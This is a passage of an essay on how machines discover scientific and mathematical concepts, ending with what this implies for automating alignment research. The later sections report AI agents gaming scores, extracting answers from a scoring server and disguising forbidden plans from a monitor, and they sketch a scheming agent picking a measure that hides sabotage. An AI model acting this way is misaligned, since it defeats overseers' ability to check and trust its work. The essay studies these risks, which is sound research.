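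The result was

δ = C₁ + e / (C₂ + C₃M)

e = Σ (C₄ + Mⱼ) / (C₅ + (C₆dⱼ)^C₇)

where δ is the excess density, M is the halo's own mass, Mⱼ and dⱼ are each neighbour's mass and distance, and the Cs are fitted constants. The average error was 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a simpler formula that adds up the masses within a fixed distance. The formula also held up better than the network it came from. When the researchers kept the densest regions out of training, the network's error rose from 0.063 on the training data to 0.142 on those regions, while the formula's rose only from 0.081 to 0.089.

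The quantity e is a composite variable that measures the combined influence of the neighbours. The researchers had designed the network to add up pairwise influences, and the search found how each influence depends on mass and distance. They had to restrict the network to get readable results. In tests with known forces, messages of 100 unrestricted numbers showed almost no linear relation to the true forces, with an R² below 0.04. Messages with only as many numbers as the simulation had dimensions gave an R² of about 0.95 or more.

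Later researchers seem to have adopted the method more than the formula. Lemos and colleagues applied the method to orbits, and *Modeling assembly bias with machine learning and symbolic regression* (2020), another study of how halos relate to their surroundings, cites it.

### Forces in a dusty plasma

*Physics-tailored machine learning reveals unexpected physics in dusty plasmas* (Yu, Abdelaleem and colleagues, 2023; journal version 2025), a study at Emory University, used a real experiment on a dusty plasma, which is an ionised gas with charged specks of dust floating in it. The researchers tracked the specks in three dimensions and trained neural networks to predict their accelerations.

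The forces between specks need not be equal and opposite. Ions stream past an upper speck and gather beneath it, where they attract the speck below, but the lower speck still repels the upper one. A network that assumed Newton's third law, as the one trained on orbits did, would therefore have got these forces wrong. Yu and colleagues instead built their model to split each acceleration into drag, the pull of the surroundings, and forces between pairs of specks. The model explained more than 99% of the variation in the accelerations. As a check, they inferred each speck's mass in two independent ways, and the results agreed.

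They then calculated the specks' charges from the learned forces. The charges were not proportional to the specks' radii, contradicting an assumption of a common theory. The distance over which the plasma screens a charge also depended on the speck's size, a dependence the usual treatment ignores.

The networks produced force curves and values for intrinsic properties. Physicists supplied the concepts of charge, screening and unequal forces, and noticed that the curves contradicted standard assumptions. The result therefore corrects a theory, which can matter more than adding a new term. *Nonreciprocal interactions drive intermittent melting of Coulomb clusters* and *Sparse identification of effective microparticle interaction potential in dusty plasma*, both from early 2026, cite the work, but it is too early to know whether the field will adopt the corrections.

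### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

In all three cases, people could read the result as a formula or a curve. With AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, people have only its network and its moves to study. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched that network for ideas that human players lacked.

They represented a concept as a direction in the network's internal numbers. AlphaZero considers many continuations before it moves, so the researchers could compare the line it preferred with lines it rejected. They searched for a direction along which the preferred line always scored higher, using as few of the internal numbers as possible. Two filters then removed most of the candidates:

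- **Can another network learn it?** They trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated the concept, and kept the concept if this version then chose better moves in new positions of the same kind.
- **Is it new to people?** They kept concepts that were easier to build from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in human games.

Four leading grandmasters tried to solve chess positions illustrating several concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions to similar positions, and then tried new ones. All four improved, by 6 to 42 percentage points. Each player faced only 12 or 16 positions per round, so the smallest gain was one more position solved. The study had no comparison group that practised without the solutions, so some of the improvement may have come from getting used to the task.

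The chess concepts are better evidence of new concepts than the variables learned from video, because other players could use them. But nobody defined them exactly. The grandmasters learned them from examples and afterwards described them in existing chess terms, such as giving up material for a better position. Chess concepts are also easy to test because AlphaZero can evaluate any new position, while a physicist has no comparable way to test an unfamiliar variable.

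### Experiments designed by computer

In Mario Krenn's work in quantum optics, people turned a machine's output into a general idea. Krenn and colleagues in Vienna wrote Melvin, a program introduced in 2016 that shuffled the parts of an optical experiment and calculated what each arrangement would produce. They wanted to create particular kinds of entanglement, in which two or more photons have a joint state that can't be split into separate states.

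One of Melvin's designs worked in a way that the researchers didn't at first understand. It used crystals that occasionally turn one laser photon into a pair, arranged so that pairs from different crystals left along the same paths. Suppose a single crystal emits both photons in state 0, and a device after it shifts both to state 1. A second crystal, further along the same paths, also emits pairs in state 0. If only one pair appears and nothing records which crystal made it, the result is a combination of both possibilities,

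(|0,0⟩ + |1,1⟩) / √2

which is entangled, although neither crystal makes entangled pairs. A third crystal and another shift add |2,2⟩. In 2017 Krenn's group published this as a general technique, "entanglement by path identity". They also found that they could draw such experiments as networks, with a point for each photon path and a line for each crystal, and read off the possible outcomes by counting ways to pair up all the points.

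The researchers gave Melvin the components and the target, and it found an arrangement. People came up with the idea that explains the arrangement and the new mathematical description. Even the physical effect had a precedent, because Leonard Mandel's group had overlapped photon paths in 1991. In 2025 Krenn and two colleagues described another program, which found designs for gravitational-wave detectors, some predicted to be more sensitive than the planned next generation. They published 50 of the best designs, partly so that others could work out why these perform so well.

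### The Unique Games proof

Machines went further in mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of results by an unpublished model, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) calls the conjecture an iconic question in the theory of how much computation problems require.

In a unique game, a player gives each of many variables one of k values. Each constraint links two variables, x and y, so that any value of x allows exactly one value of y. If k is 5, a constraint might be that y is 3 more than x, wrapping around to 0 after 4. When some assignment satisfies every constraint, a computer can easily find it by trying each value of one variable and following the consequences. The conjecture is that the problem becomes very hard as soon as a few constraints must fail, so that for large enough k, it is NP-hard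 even to tell games where an assignment can satisfy 99% of the constraints from games where none can satisfy more than 1%.

Mathematicians prove results of this kind by turning a problem already known to be hard into a game. They replace each possible answer with a long coded table and use noise to test it. A table that correctly encodes an answer should pass nearly every time, and no other table should pass often. By 2018 researchers had a version in which correct tables satisfied about half the constraints, but they could not build one in which correct tables satisfied nearly all of them.

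Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, describes the device that closed this gap, which Xie calls a latent alphabet gadget. It places the space K of possible answers inside a larger space V of bit strings, and a decoder C turns each string x in V into an answer. For every k in K, the decoder obeys

C(x + k) = C(x) + k

so that shifting the string by k shifts the answer by k. The random noise, a, has to meet two conditions that pull against each other. Adding it to the string must rarely change the decoded answer. But any large enough set of linear checks involving the answer must detect the noise at least one time in eight.

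No linear decoder can meet both conditions. For a linear C, the change in the answer is C(a), and C is a set of linear checks, so the noise would change the answer at least one time in eight. The proof therefore uses a nonlinear decoder, built from products such as x₂x₃ in nested blocks. Honest tables then pass nearly always, and an existing theorem by Subhash Khot, Dor Minzer and Muli Safra shows that the test still catches the others. In 2018 Boaz Barak, Pravesh Kothari and David Steurer had proposed more complicated tests for the same purpose but couldn't make them fit together. The new proof keeps the simpler test and changes the noise.

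Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, called the device "a completely new bizarre code with a noise test", though she still suspected that a proof with a more natural code exists (Aaronson, 2026, *The Mathocalypse*). Xie's literature search also found no earlier match, but a language model did the searching and could have missed one. According to Xie, the model took up the conjecture as a step towards a different problem it had been asked about.

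This is the clearest case of a machine inventing a mathematical object for a purpose. The rest of the proof uses known tools, as is typical of the release. Xie examined 38 of its 372 groups of results and found many new devices inside proofs, but no new conjecture and no new theory comparable to the large frameworks of modern number theory. Those 38 groups favoured famous problems, so the remaining groups may differ. The novelty often came from using an established theorem in an unexpected setting. For example, a 2009 result about simple circuits helped to prove a statement about prime factors.

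It takes work to find out how much of a machine's result is new. In *Good Quantum Locally Testable Codes from Product Expansion*, Bafna, Li and Nguyen (2026) present GPT-6's construction of error-correcting codes for quantum computers. They spent significant effort understanding the construction and traced many of its ideas to earlier papers.

### The Riemann hypothesis and elliptic curves

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which is first defined as the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … and then extended to complex numbers s. The hypothesis is that all the function's zeros, apart from a well-understood set, have real part ½. The positions of the zeros control how irregularly the prime numbers are spread.

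OpenAI's October release contained a weaker theorem, that no zero has a real part above 7/8. Number theorists had expected even this to need new concepts. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), the proof needed none and relied on previously hidden connections between existing ones. Alexander Dunn, whose techniques the proof used, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

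On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis, made with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. In March, Terence Tao had said that a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof is too long and rough to say yet whether it offers new ideas for other fields.

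*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into three stages. The first and hardest uses theta lifts, Galois representations and methods from Iwasawa theory, all established parts of number theory, to bound certain sums over primes. The second shows that a zero to the right of the critical line would break this bound, and the third uses a known symmetry of the zeta function to rule out zeros on the left. In *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), the number theorist Filippo Nuccio says that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. The proof looks more like Tao's new connection than a new type of mathematics, but its 17 million lines could easily contain a device as original as the Unique Games code.

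Credit is also harder to divide here than for OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. Alpöge, an expert, guided Claude for months and may therefore have supplied or recognised some of the key ideas.

By contrast, AI-assisted searches for elliptic curves have found new examples without adding a concept. An elliptic curve has an equation such as y² = x³ + ax + b, and its rank is the number of independent points needed to generate its infinite families of solutions in fractions. Quanta Magazine reported in November 2026 that the searches had raised the record rank from at least 29 to at least 32 since August, using a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. They didn't settle whether ranks have a limit.

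### Proofs and laws of nature

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the formal statement correctly expresses the hypothesis, that the code compiles, that it proves the statement, and that several independent checkers accept the proof. These four checks settle whether the theorem is true, but they don't test whether the proof contains a concept that anyone will want to use again.

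No similar check exists for a law of nature. Different formulas can fit the same measurements, as the altered-law tests showed, and further data can overturn any of them. A scientific concept can also fail because the thing it describes doesn't exist. Le Verrier used the same kind of reasoning to predict Neptune and to propose Vulcan, but only Neptune exists. A mathematician who defines a new code needs only to show that it has the required properties.

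This difference also affects the search. A program that writes proofs can try millions of steps and reliably check each one without an experiment, while a program looking for a law has to choose measurements, cope with noise and decide whether data that don't fit are an error or a discovery. In the altered-law tests, current models often made that last decision badly.

The deletion test for new terms doesn't work on proofs either. It would class "latent alphabet gadget" as a mere composite, like momentum, because a reader can replace the term with its full definition wherever it occurs. It would also class "prime number" and nearly every other mathematical term that way. In mathematics, the important question is whether a definition makes other results possible, and Xie gives one early example. Another proof in the October release introduced a lemma about simplifying logical formulas and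 used it to show that certain three-layer circuits must be very large. Xie reports using the lemma to extend the result to circuits with any fixed number of layers.

People also chose the targets. The Unique Games Conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis were precise statements before any machine worked on them, so the proofs are part of what Battleday and Gershman call the easy problem, however difficult they were. Hempel's claim was about terms that explain observations, and no proof directly tests that claim.

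## What this implies for automating alignment research

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what people intend and checking that they do. A leading plan for keeping very capable systems safe is to have AI agents do a growing share of this research. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that the plan could fail even if no agent tries to sabotage it.

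How much we can learn about this plan from the record of law discovery depends on the task. Some alignment tasks come with variables and an automatic score, as symbolic regression does. In others, nobody has the right variables yet, but anyone who proposes one can test predictions made with it, as Ohm could with resistance. In a third group, researchers disagree about what to measure, for instance about what counts as a goal or as deception.

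### Tasks with an automatic score

Weak-to-strong supervision means training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgments. It stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems smarter than themselves. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a 2026 project at Anthropic, gave this problem to a team of AI agents. The score was the "performance gap recovered",

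PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

where each term is an accuracy, and the ceiling is what the strong student reaches when it trains on correct answers. If the teacher gets 60% right, the ceiling is 80% and the student reaches 75%, the PGR is 0.75.

The main task was to predict which of two chat replies people prefer. The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the student 4 billion. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel, each on its own isolated computer. They proposed methods, trained models, and shared results and code. They never received the correct answers, but they could send predictions to a server that returned the PGR.

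Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. The comparison favours the agents because they put in 800 hours between them, far more than two people can work in a week, and could query the server as often as they liked. As Wen and colleagues acknowledge, the test set had effectively become a validation set, which researchers use to choose between methods, so some of the 0.97 may come from fitting it.

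The agents' methods combined known ingredients. One method, which scored 0.93, found a direction inside the student that separates true from false without using labels, then favoured training examples where this direction agreed with the teacher. It also adjusted the student to give consistent answers when the two replies swapped places. Another, which scored 0.75, rated each training example by four signals, such as whether similar examples had the same label, and kept the top half. This rating is a composite variable built from standard measures, though Wen and colleagues call the method alien. Without guidance, the agents soon converged on a few approaches. They did much better when people gave each one a different, loosely described research direction to start from.

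The methods transferred unevenly. When the researchers applied two of them to checking mathematics and computer code, the best method worked on both. The other worked only on mathematics, because it relied on the student's unaided guesses, which were much worse for code. The researchers also took a method that had scored 0.78 and tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, where it gained half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect it failed because they extracted the model's preferences badly, not because the idea can't work at that scale.

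The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. In mathematics, they noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually right, so they could ignore the teacher. In coding, they ran the programs. They also extracted correct answers from the server by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the score rose. Wen and colleagues had tried to remove shortcuts but had predicted none of these. Some of the shortcuts still worked on harder held-out problems, so success there didn't show that a method was sound, just as in the altered-law tests a good fit didn't show that a formula was valid.

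A follow-up in August 2026 covered a wider range of alignment problems. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 train small open models to avoid ten known failures, including sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistakes), deception and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a score). For each failure, the agents tried to improve three to five benchmarks at once. The overall score was a geometric mean, so a method that failed to improve any one benchmark scored zero.

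The best methods closed between 26% (sycophancy) and 96% (reward hacking) of the gap to a perfect score. They also helped on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety each spent up to eight hours developing ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while each of the agents' results is the best of roughly 150 attempts. In a fairer comparison, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

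Most of the agents' methods stayed close to the published literature. On sycophancy, 98% followed a technique from a single 2023 paper. When the researchers added a judge that accepted only novel methods, the winning method's novelty rating rose from 39 to 64, compared with 36 for the human ideas. In a separate audit, the more novel method did worse on sycophancy, though a similar experiment on power seeking produced a much better method. So agents can produce unusual ideas when required to, if a score is available to separate good ideas from bad.

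In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Training on about 2,400 examples closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for Anthropic's full training. But the agent had been optimising for its score on the same audit used to measure the result, and the audit covered only the ten failures. Chen and colleagues point out that there is no benchmark for a failure nobody has noticed, so an agent has no score to improve.

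### Looking for variables inside a network

Interpretability researchers try to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal numbers. They can read every number but don't know which combinations are meaningful, much like someone looking for a pendulum's angle in a grid of pixels. Unlike astronomers, they can also change any number and see what happens.

Neurons, units that each compute a single number called an activation, are the obvious candidates for variables, but Anthropic (2023) judged them to be the wrong choice because many respond to unrelated things. For example, one neuron in an image network responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores each concept as a pattern across many neurons.

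Sparse autoencoders try to recover those patterns. Instead of a narrow bottleneck, they have a very long list of possible "features", of which only a few may be active at once:

activations ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed pattern across the neurons, and each f is how strongly that feature is present. Suppose two neurons carry three concepts, with the patterns A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.7, 0.7). If the activations are (0.7, 0.7), they could have come from C alone, or from A and B together at strength 0.7. The autoencoder uses C because that takes one feature instead of two, which is wrong if A and B actually occurred together.

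This preference for few features is an inductive bias, and researchers dispute whether the features it selects are variables the network itself uses. Retraining an autoencoder from a different random start can produce a partly different set of features, just as the variables learned from video changed with each restart. Even in networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, autoencoders can find features that score well on common measures.

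*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* labelled each feature with the next token it was most associated with, then tested the label by removing the feature. If the label is right, the removal should harm the prediction of that token more than the prediction of other tokens. This happened in 45% of 405 cases, but in only 0.5% for equally active control features. The labels therefore carry real information, but more than half failed this causal test. Some of those may still be correct, because the test may have been too insensitive to confirm them.

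In 2026 several researchers returned to studying single neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) found that neurons describe a language model's computation with as few active units as autoencoder features do. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argued that researchers had misread the original evidence for superposition. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, the image network that many early studies used, were easy to interpret. Later improvements in network design raised that share to between 99% and 100%, with the same network size and training data. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, also estimates that about 90% of neurons in a language model have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately.

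A neuron that looks like an arbitrary mixture when judged by its inputs can turn out to do one thing when judged by its output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, give the example of a neuron in a Llama model that becomes active for a question about the author of the fourth Gospel and for one about a password-cracking tool. The questions are unrelated, but the answers are John and John the Ripper, and the neuron makes the word "John" more likely in both cases. In about 99% of the cases they sampled, a neuron did not contribute two unrelated concepts at once.

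Whole computations may be hard to read even if single neurons are easy to read. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) kept only the 320 most active of 4,096 neurons for each word in one language model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same limit on error to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, but the largest Gemma 3 model still needed about 20 times as many per word as the smallest. Connections between variables can also mislead. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain that even with a perfect list of features, features that never interact could appear strongly linked.

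Agents already do some of this work. In the study by Tigges and colleagues, agents described what each neuron does, and the researchers tested whether the description could predict when the neuron would be active. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons with a Claude agent or a simple similarity search. The selected neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than a classifier trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into models.

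These results suggest that agents can label variables once someone has chosen the unit and decided what counts as its meaning. They are weaker evidence that agents could have made those choices themselves. A description in English has to use concepts that already have names, so a neuron that tracks something no one has thought of may get a vague description. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) raises a related doubt. One original aim of interpretability was to anticipate problems, but a description that fits a neuron's behaviour on familiar text may not hold in situations the text doesn't cover.

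### When researchers disagree about what to measure

Suppose a coding agent reports that all its tests passed when two failed. Whether this is deception depends on the definition and on what led to the report.

| What led to the report | It is false | The agent had information that contradicted it | The agent made it in order to mislead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent never ran the tests | yes | no | no |
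| It saw the failures, but training had rewarded reports of success | yes | yes | disputed |
| It planned to hide the failures from a reviewer | yes | yes | yes |

These three reports contain three cases of deception by the first definition, two by the second, and one or two by the third. More tests would make each count more precise but wouldn't show which one matters. The benchmarks that Chen and colleagues used count a statement as deception if the model privately knows it is false. That definition is sensible, but applying it also requires a theory of what a neural network knows.

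Goals raise a similar problem. Ma, Liang and Zhu (2026), in *OptScientist*, introduced a system that watches what happens in many situations and infers what is being maximised. It assumes that the outcome y in a situation x solves

maximise U(x, y), subject to constraints

and searches for a formula for U and for the constraints. A neural network first learns to give observed outcomes higher scores than the alternatives, and symbolic regression then turns its scores into formulas. On 99 test problems based on physics equations, the system fully recovered the true law for 88 with discrete outcomes and 78 with continuous ones. From data on how people make risky choices, it found a formula that combines the expected reward, the mental cost of switching options, and the reward from the option not taken.

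A tool like this might help researchers infer an AI system's goals, but it can't determine what counts as a goal. A thermostat's behaviour fits the formula "minimise the difference from 20 °C", and people disagree about whether that means it has a goal. Several objectives can also fit the same behaviour. An AI system that aims to tell the truth and one that aims to say whatever its overseer will accept as true behave identically whenever the overseer can check the answer. Their behaviour differs only when the overseer can't check, and then nobody can supply the correct answers needed to tell them apart. Both objectives would meet Ma and colleagues' standard, which requires only that a recovered law reproduce the observable consequences of the true one.

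In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people can evaluate it. In "number-go-up" work, they check whether a score improved, as in the weak-to-strong experiment. In "normal science", they judge whether experiments, predictions and mathematics support a claim, and the natural sciences have a good record of reaching agreement this way. In conceptual research, they can only think and argue, and Carlsmith's examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debates, where disagreements often last. He also puts parts of alignment research in this group, including work on what agency is, how AI systems might become dangerous, and whether the evidence as a whole shows that a system is safe.

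By this definition, general relativity is not conceptual research, because physicists could check it with mathematics and observations, although Carlsmith calls it a giant conceptual breakthrough. A new framework may therefore be fairly easy to check even when it is very hard to invent. A definition of deception, by contrast, is easy to propose but hard to check. Carlsmith worries mostly about checking ideas, but tests of automated law discovery mostly measure the ability to invent them.

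The boundary between normal science and conceptual research is less clear in practice, because an experiment can be sound in every other way and still rest on a conceptual choice that nobody has thought to question. Carlsmith rightly counts interpretability experiments as empirical, but for years researchers running them often judged neurons by what activates them instead of by what they contribute.

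### Is there a conceptual bottleneck?

Carlsmith expects building a safe superintelligence to require a good deal of conceptual work, but he is cautiously optimistic that people can build an AI researcher as good as the best humans mostly through empirical work. They could then use huge amounts of automated empirical research to improve their methods for checking conceptual work. For example, they could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI system's training data and test whether physicists from other fields reach the right answers when working with that system. They could also plant subtle errors in philosophical arguments and test which methods help people find them.

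Wen and colleagues think a general solution to weak-to-strong supervision would help agents make progress on problems that have no automatic score. They also question whether agents need "research taste", the ability to tell which ideas are worth pursuing, since trying a wide variety of ideas might work just as well.

Variety can replace taste only if something reliably picks out the good ideas. In the weak-to-strong experiment, the scoring server did this. People would have to judge a proposed definition of honesty, and in the altered-law tests, agents often found a good candidate and then submitted a worse one. Carlsmith's string theory test is also easier than the real problem, because experts already know the right answers. Success there would be encouraging, but someone would still have to judge whether it carries over to questions that no expert can answer.

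The pessimistic case could be right even if agents are good at research. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute divide research into crisp tasks, which have clear criteria for success, and fuzzy ones, which don't. They are most concerned about fuzzy tasks that people systematically misjudge. Agents trained on human judgments of these tasks learn to produce work that looks right to people, so the remaining errors will tend to be ones that people miss.

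The most important fuzzy task is to combine the evidence into an overall estimate of whether a new AI system is safe. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a system is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If all ten rest on the same assumption and are wrong exactly when it is false, that chance is one in five. Copies of the same model are likely to share assumptions, and they can write far more papers than people can compare.

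Bowkis and colleagues accept that human researchers also make mistakes and share assumptions. They note that physicists believed in the ether for decades before experiments and new theories corrected them. With a very capable AI system, the correction might come only after people had deployed it and it had done catastrophic harm. This is a good reason to demand a higher standard, but it applies to human alignment research as well. It is plausible that agents' errors would be harder to find than human ones, but this is mostly untested. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing it by having one team hide errors in a collection of research papers while another team, with help from agents, tries to find them.

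Leading models never proposed unseen particles in the dark matter world, but this does not show that agents will be unable to find the missing concepts in alignment. The models already had the concept they needed and failed to judge that it applied. Interpretability also gives agents much better access to what they are studying. A narrower concern from the altered-law tests is that an agent that explains away surprising data within its first theory could do the same with early signs of a danger that has no benchmark.

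A model invented a strange code to prove the Unique Games Conjecture, which is good evidence that machines can invent useful abstractions and not just vary textbook ideas. Such a model might also produce the concepts that alignment lacks. But the code only had to help prove a statement that people had already made precise. If a machine proved that an AI system satisfies some formal definition of honesty, a proof checker could not confirm that the definition captures what people mean by honesty. Automated proofs could help a great deal where researchers already agree on a definition.

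The evidence points more strongly to a bottleneck in choosing and checking concepts than in producing them. Any bottleneck in choosing and checking could also ease as models improve. In 2025, Carlsmith already found models useful for working on conceptual questions and better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates.

### Checking a concept that only a machine holds

The hardest case would be a concept that works but that no human understands. Shalyt and colleagues consider that some AI discoveries may rely on mathematics that AI systems can share with one another but can't explain to people. Such a discovery would be hard to recognise, and they suggest measuring how much it simplifies predictions. But simplicity is not enough, as the description that replaced every state with zero showed.

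Suppose an agent reports a quantity q, calculated from thousands of neurons in another model, and predicts that the model will take a harmful action whenever q is high. No English description of q fits. People could still test it in several ways:

- They could fix the program that calculates q, then choose new situations themselves and see whether its predictions hold.
- They could raise and lower q inside the model and see whether its behaviour changes as predicted, and compare this with the effect of changing other quantities by the same amount.
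- They could teach q to another model, or to people through examples, and test whether it helps them with new cases, as the chess researchers did with AlphaZero's concepts.

Passing all three tests would show that q is useful and probably causes the behaviour, but not that q is high before every kind of harmful action. If one kind appears only when the model has real power, there may be no safe way to include it in the tests. Knowing what q measures would help, because researchers could then work out where it should fail.

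A misaligned agent could exploit this gap without falsifying anything. Because variables are not unique, it might find ten versions of q that do equally well on every test people can run. If one of them stays low during a particular kind of sabotage, an agent planning that sabotage would have a reason to choose it. The agent could report that version with accurate data and working code, and a reviewer who repeated every experiment would get the same results.

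Carlsmith explains why the source of a result matters in such cases. A detective may believe a detailed, consistent alibi because the suspect seems unable to invent one, but the same alibi is much weaker evidence from someone who could. Likewise, checks that catch honest mistakes may miss deliberate ones. Carlsmith adds that a scheming AI system, one that secretly pursues power for its own ends, could also withhold good research, and checking the work it submits would not reveal this. He is more hopeful about getting sound empirical research from such a system than sound conceptual research, because the checks on empirical work are stronger.

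There is already some evidence that agents work around reviewers, though not that they scheme. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score, and in 8, an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the monitor that approves methods. The agents described their intentions in their written reasoning, which made them easier to catch, and the researchers note that the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

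Some precautions make manipulation harder. Chen and colleagues required each agent to write up its method before seeing any results, and a monitor compared the write-up with the code. For a quantity like q, people could also ask models from different developers to search for versions that pass the same tests but disagree with q elsewhere. Any disagreement would point to a situation worth testing. But models trained on much of the same text might overlook the same situations, and someone would still have to decide which version was right.
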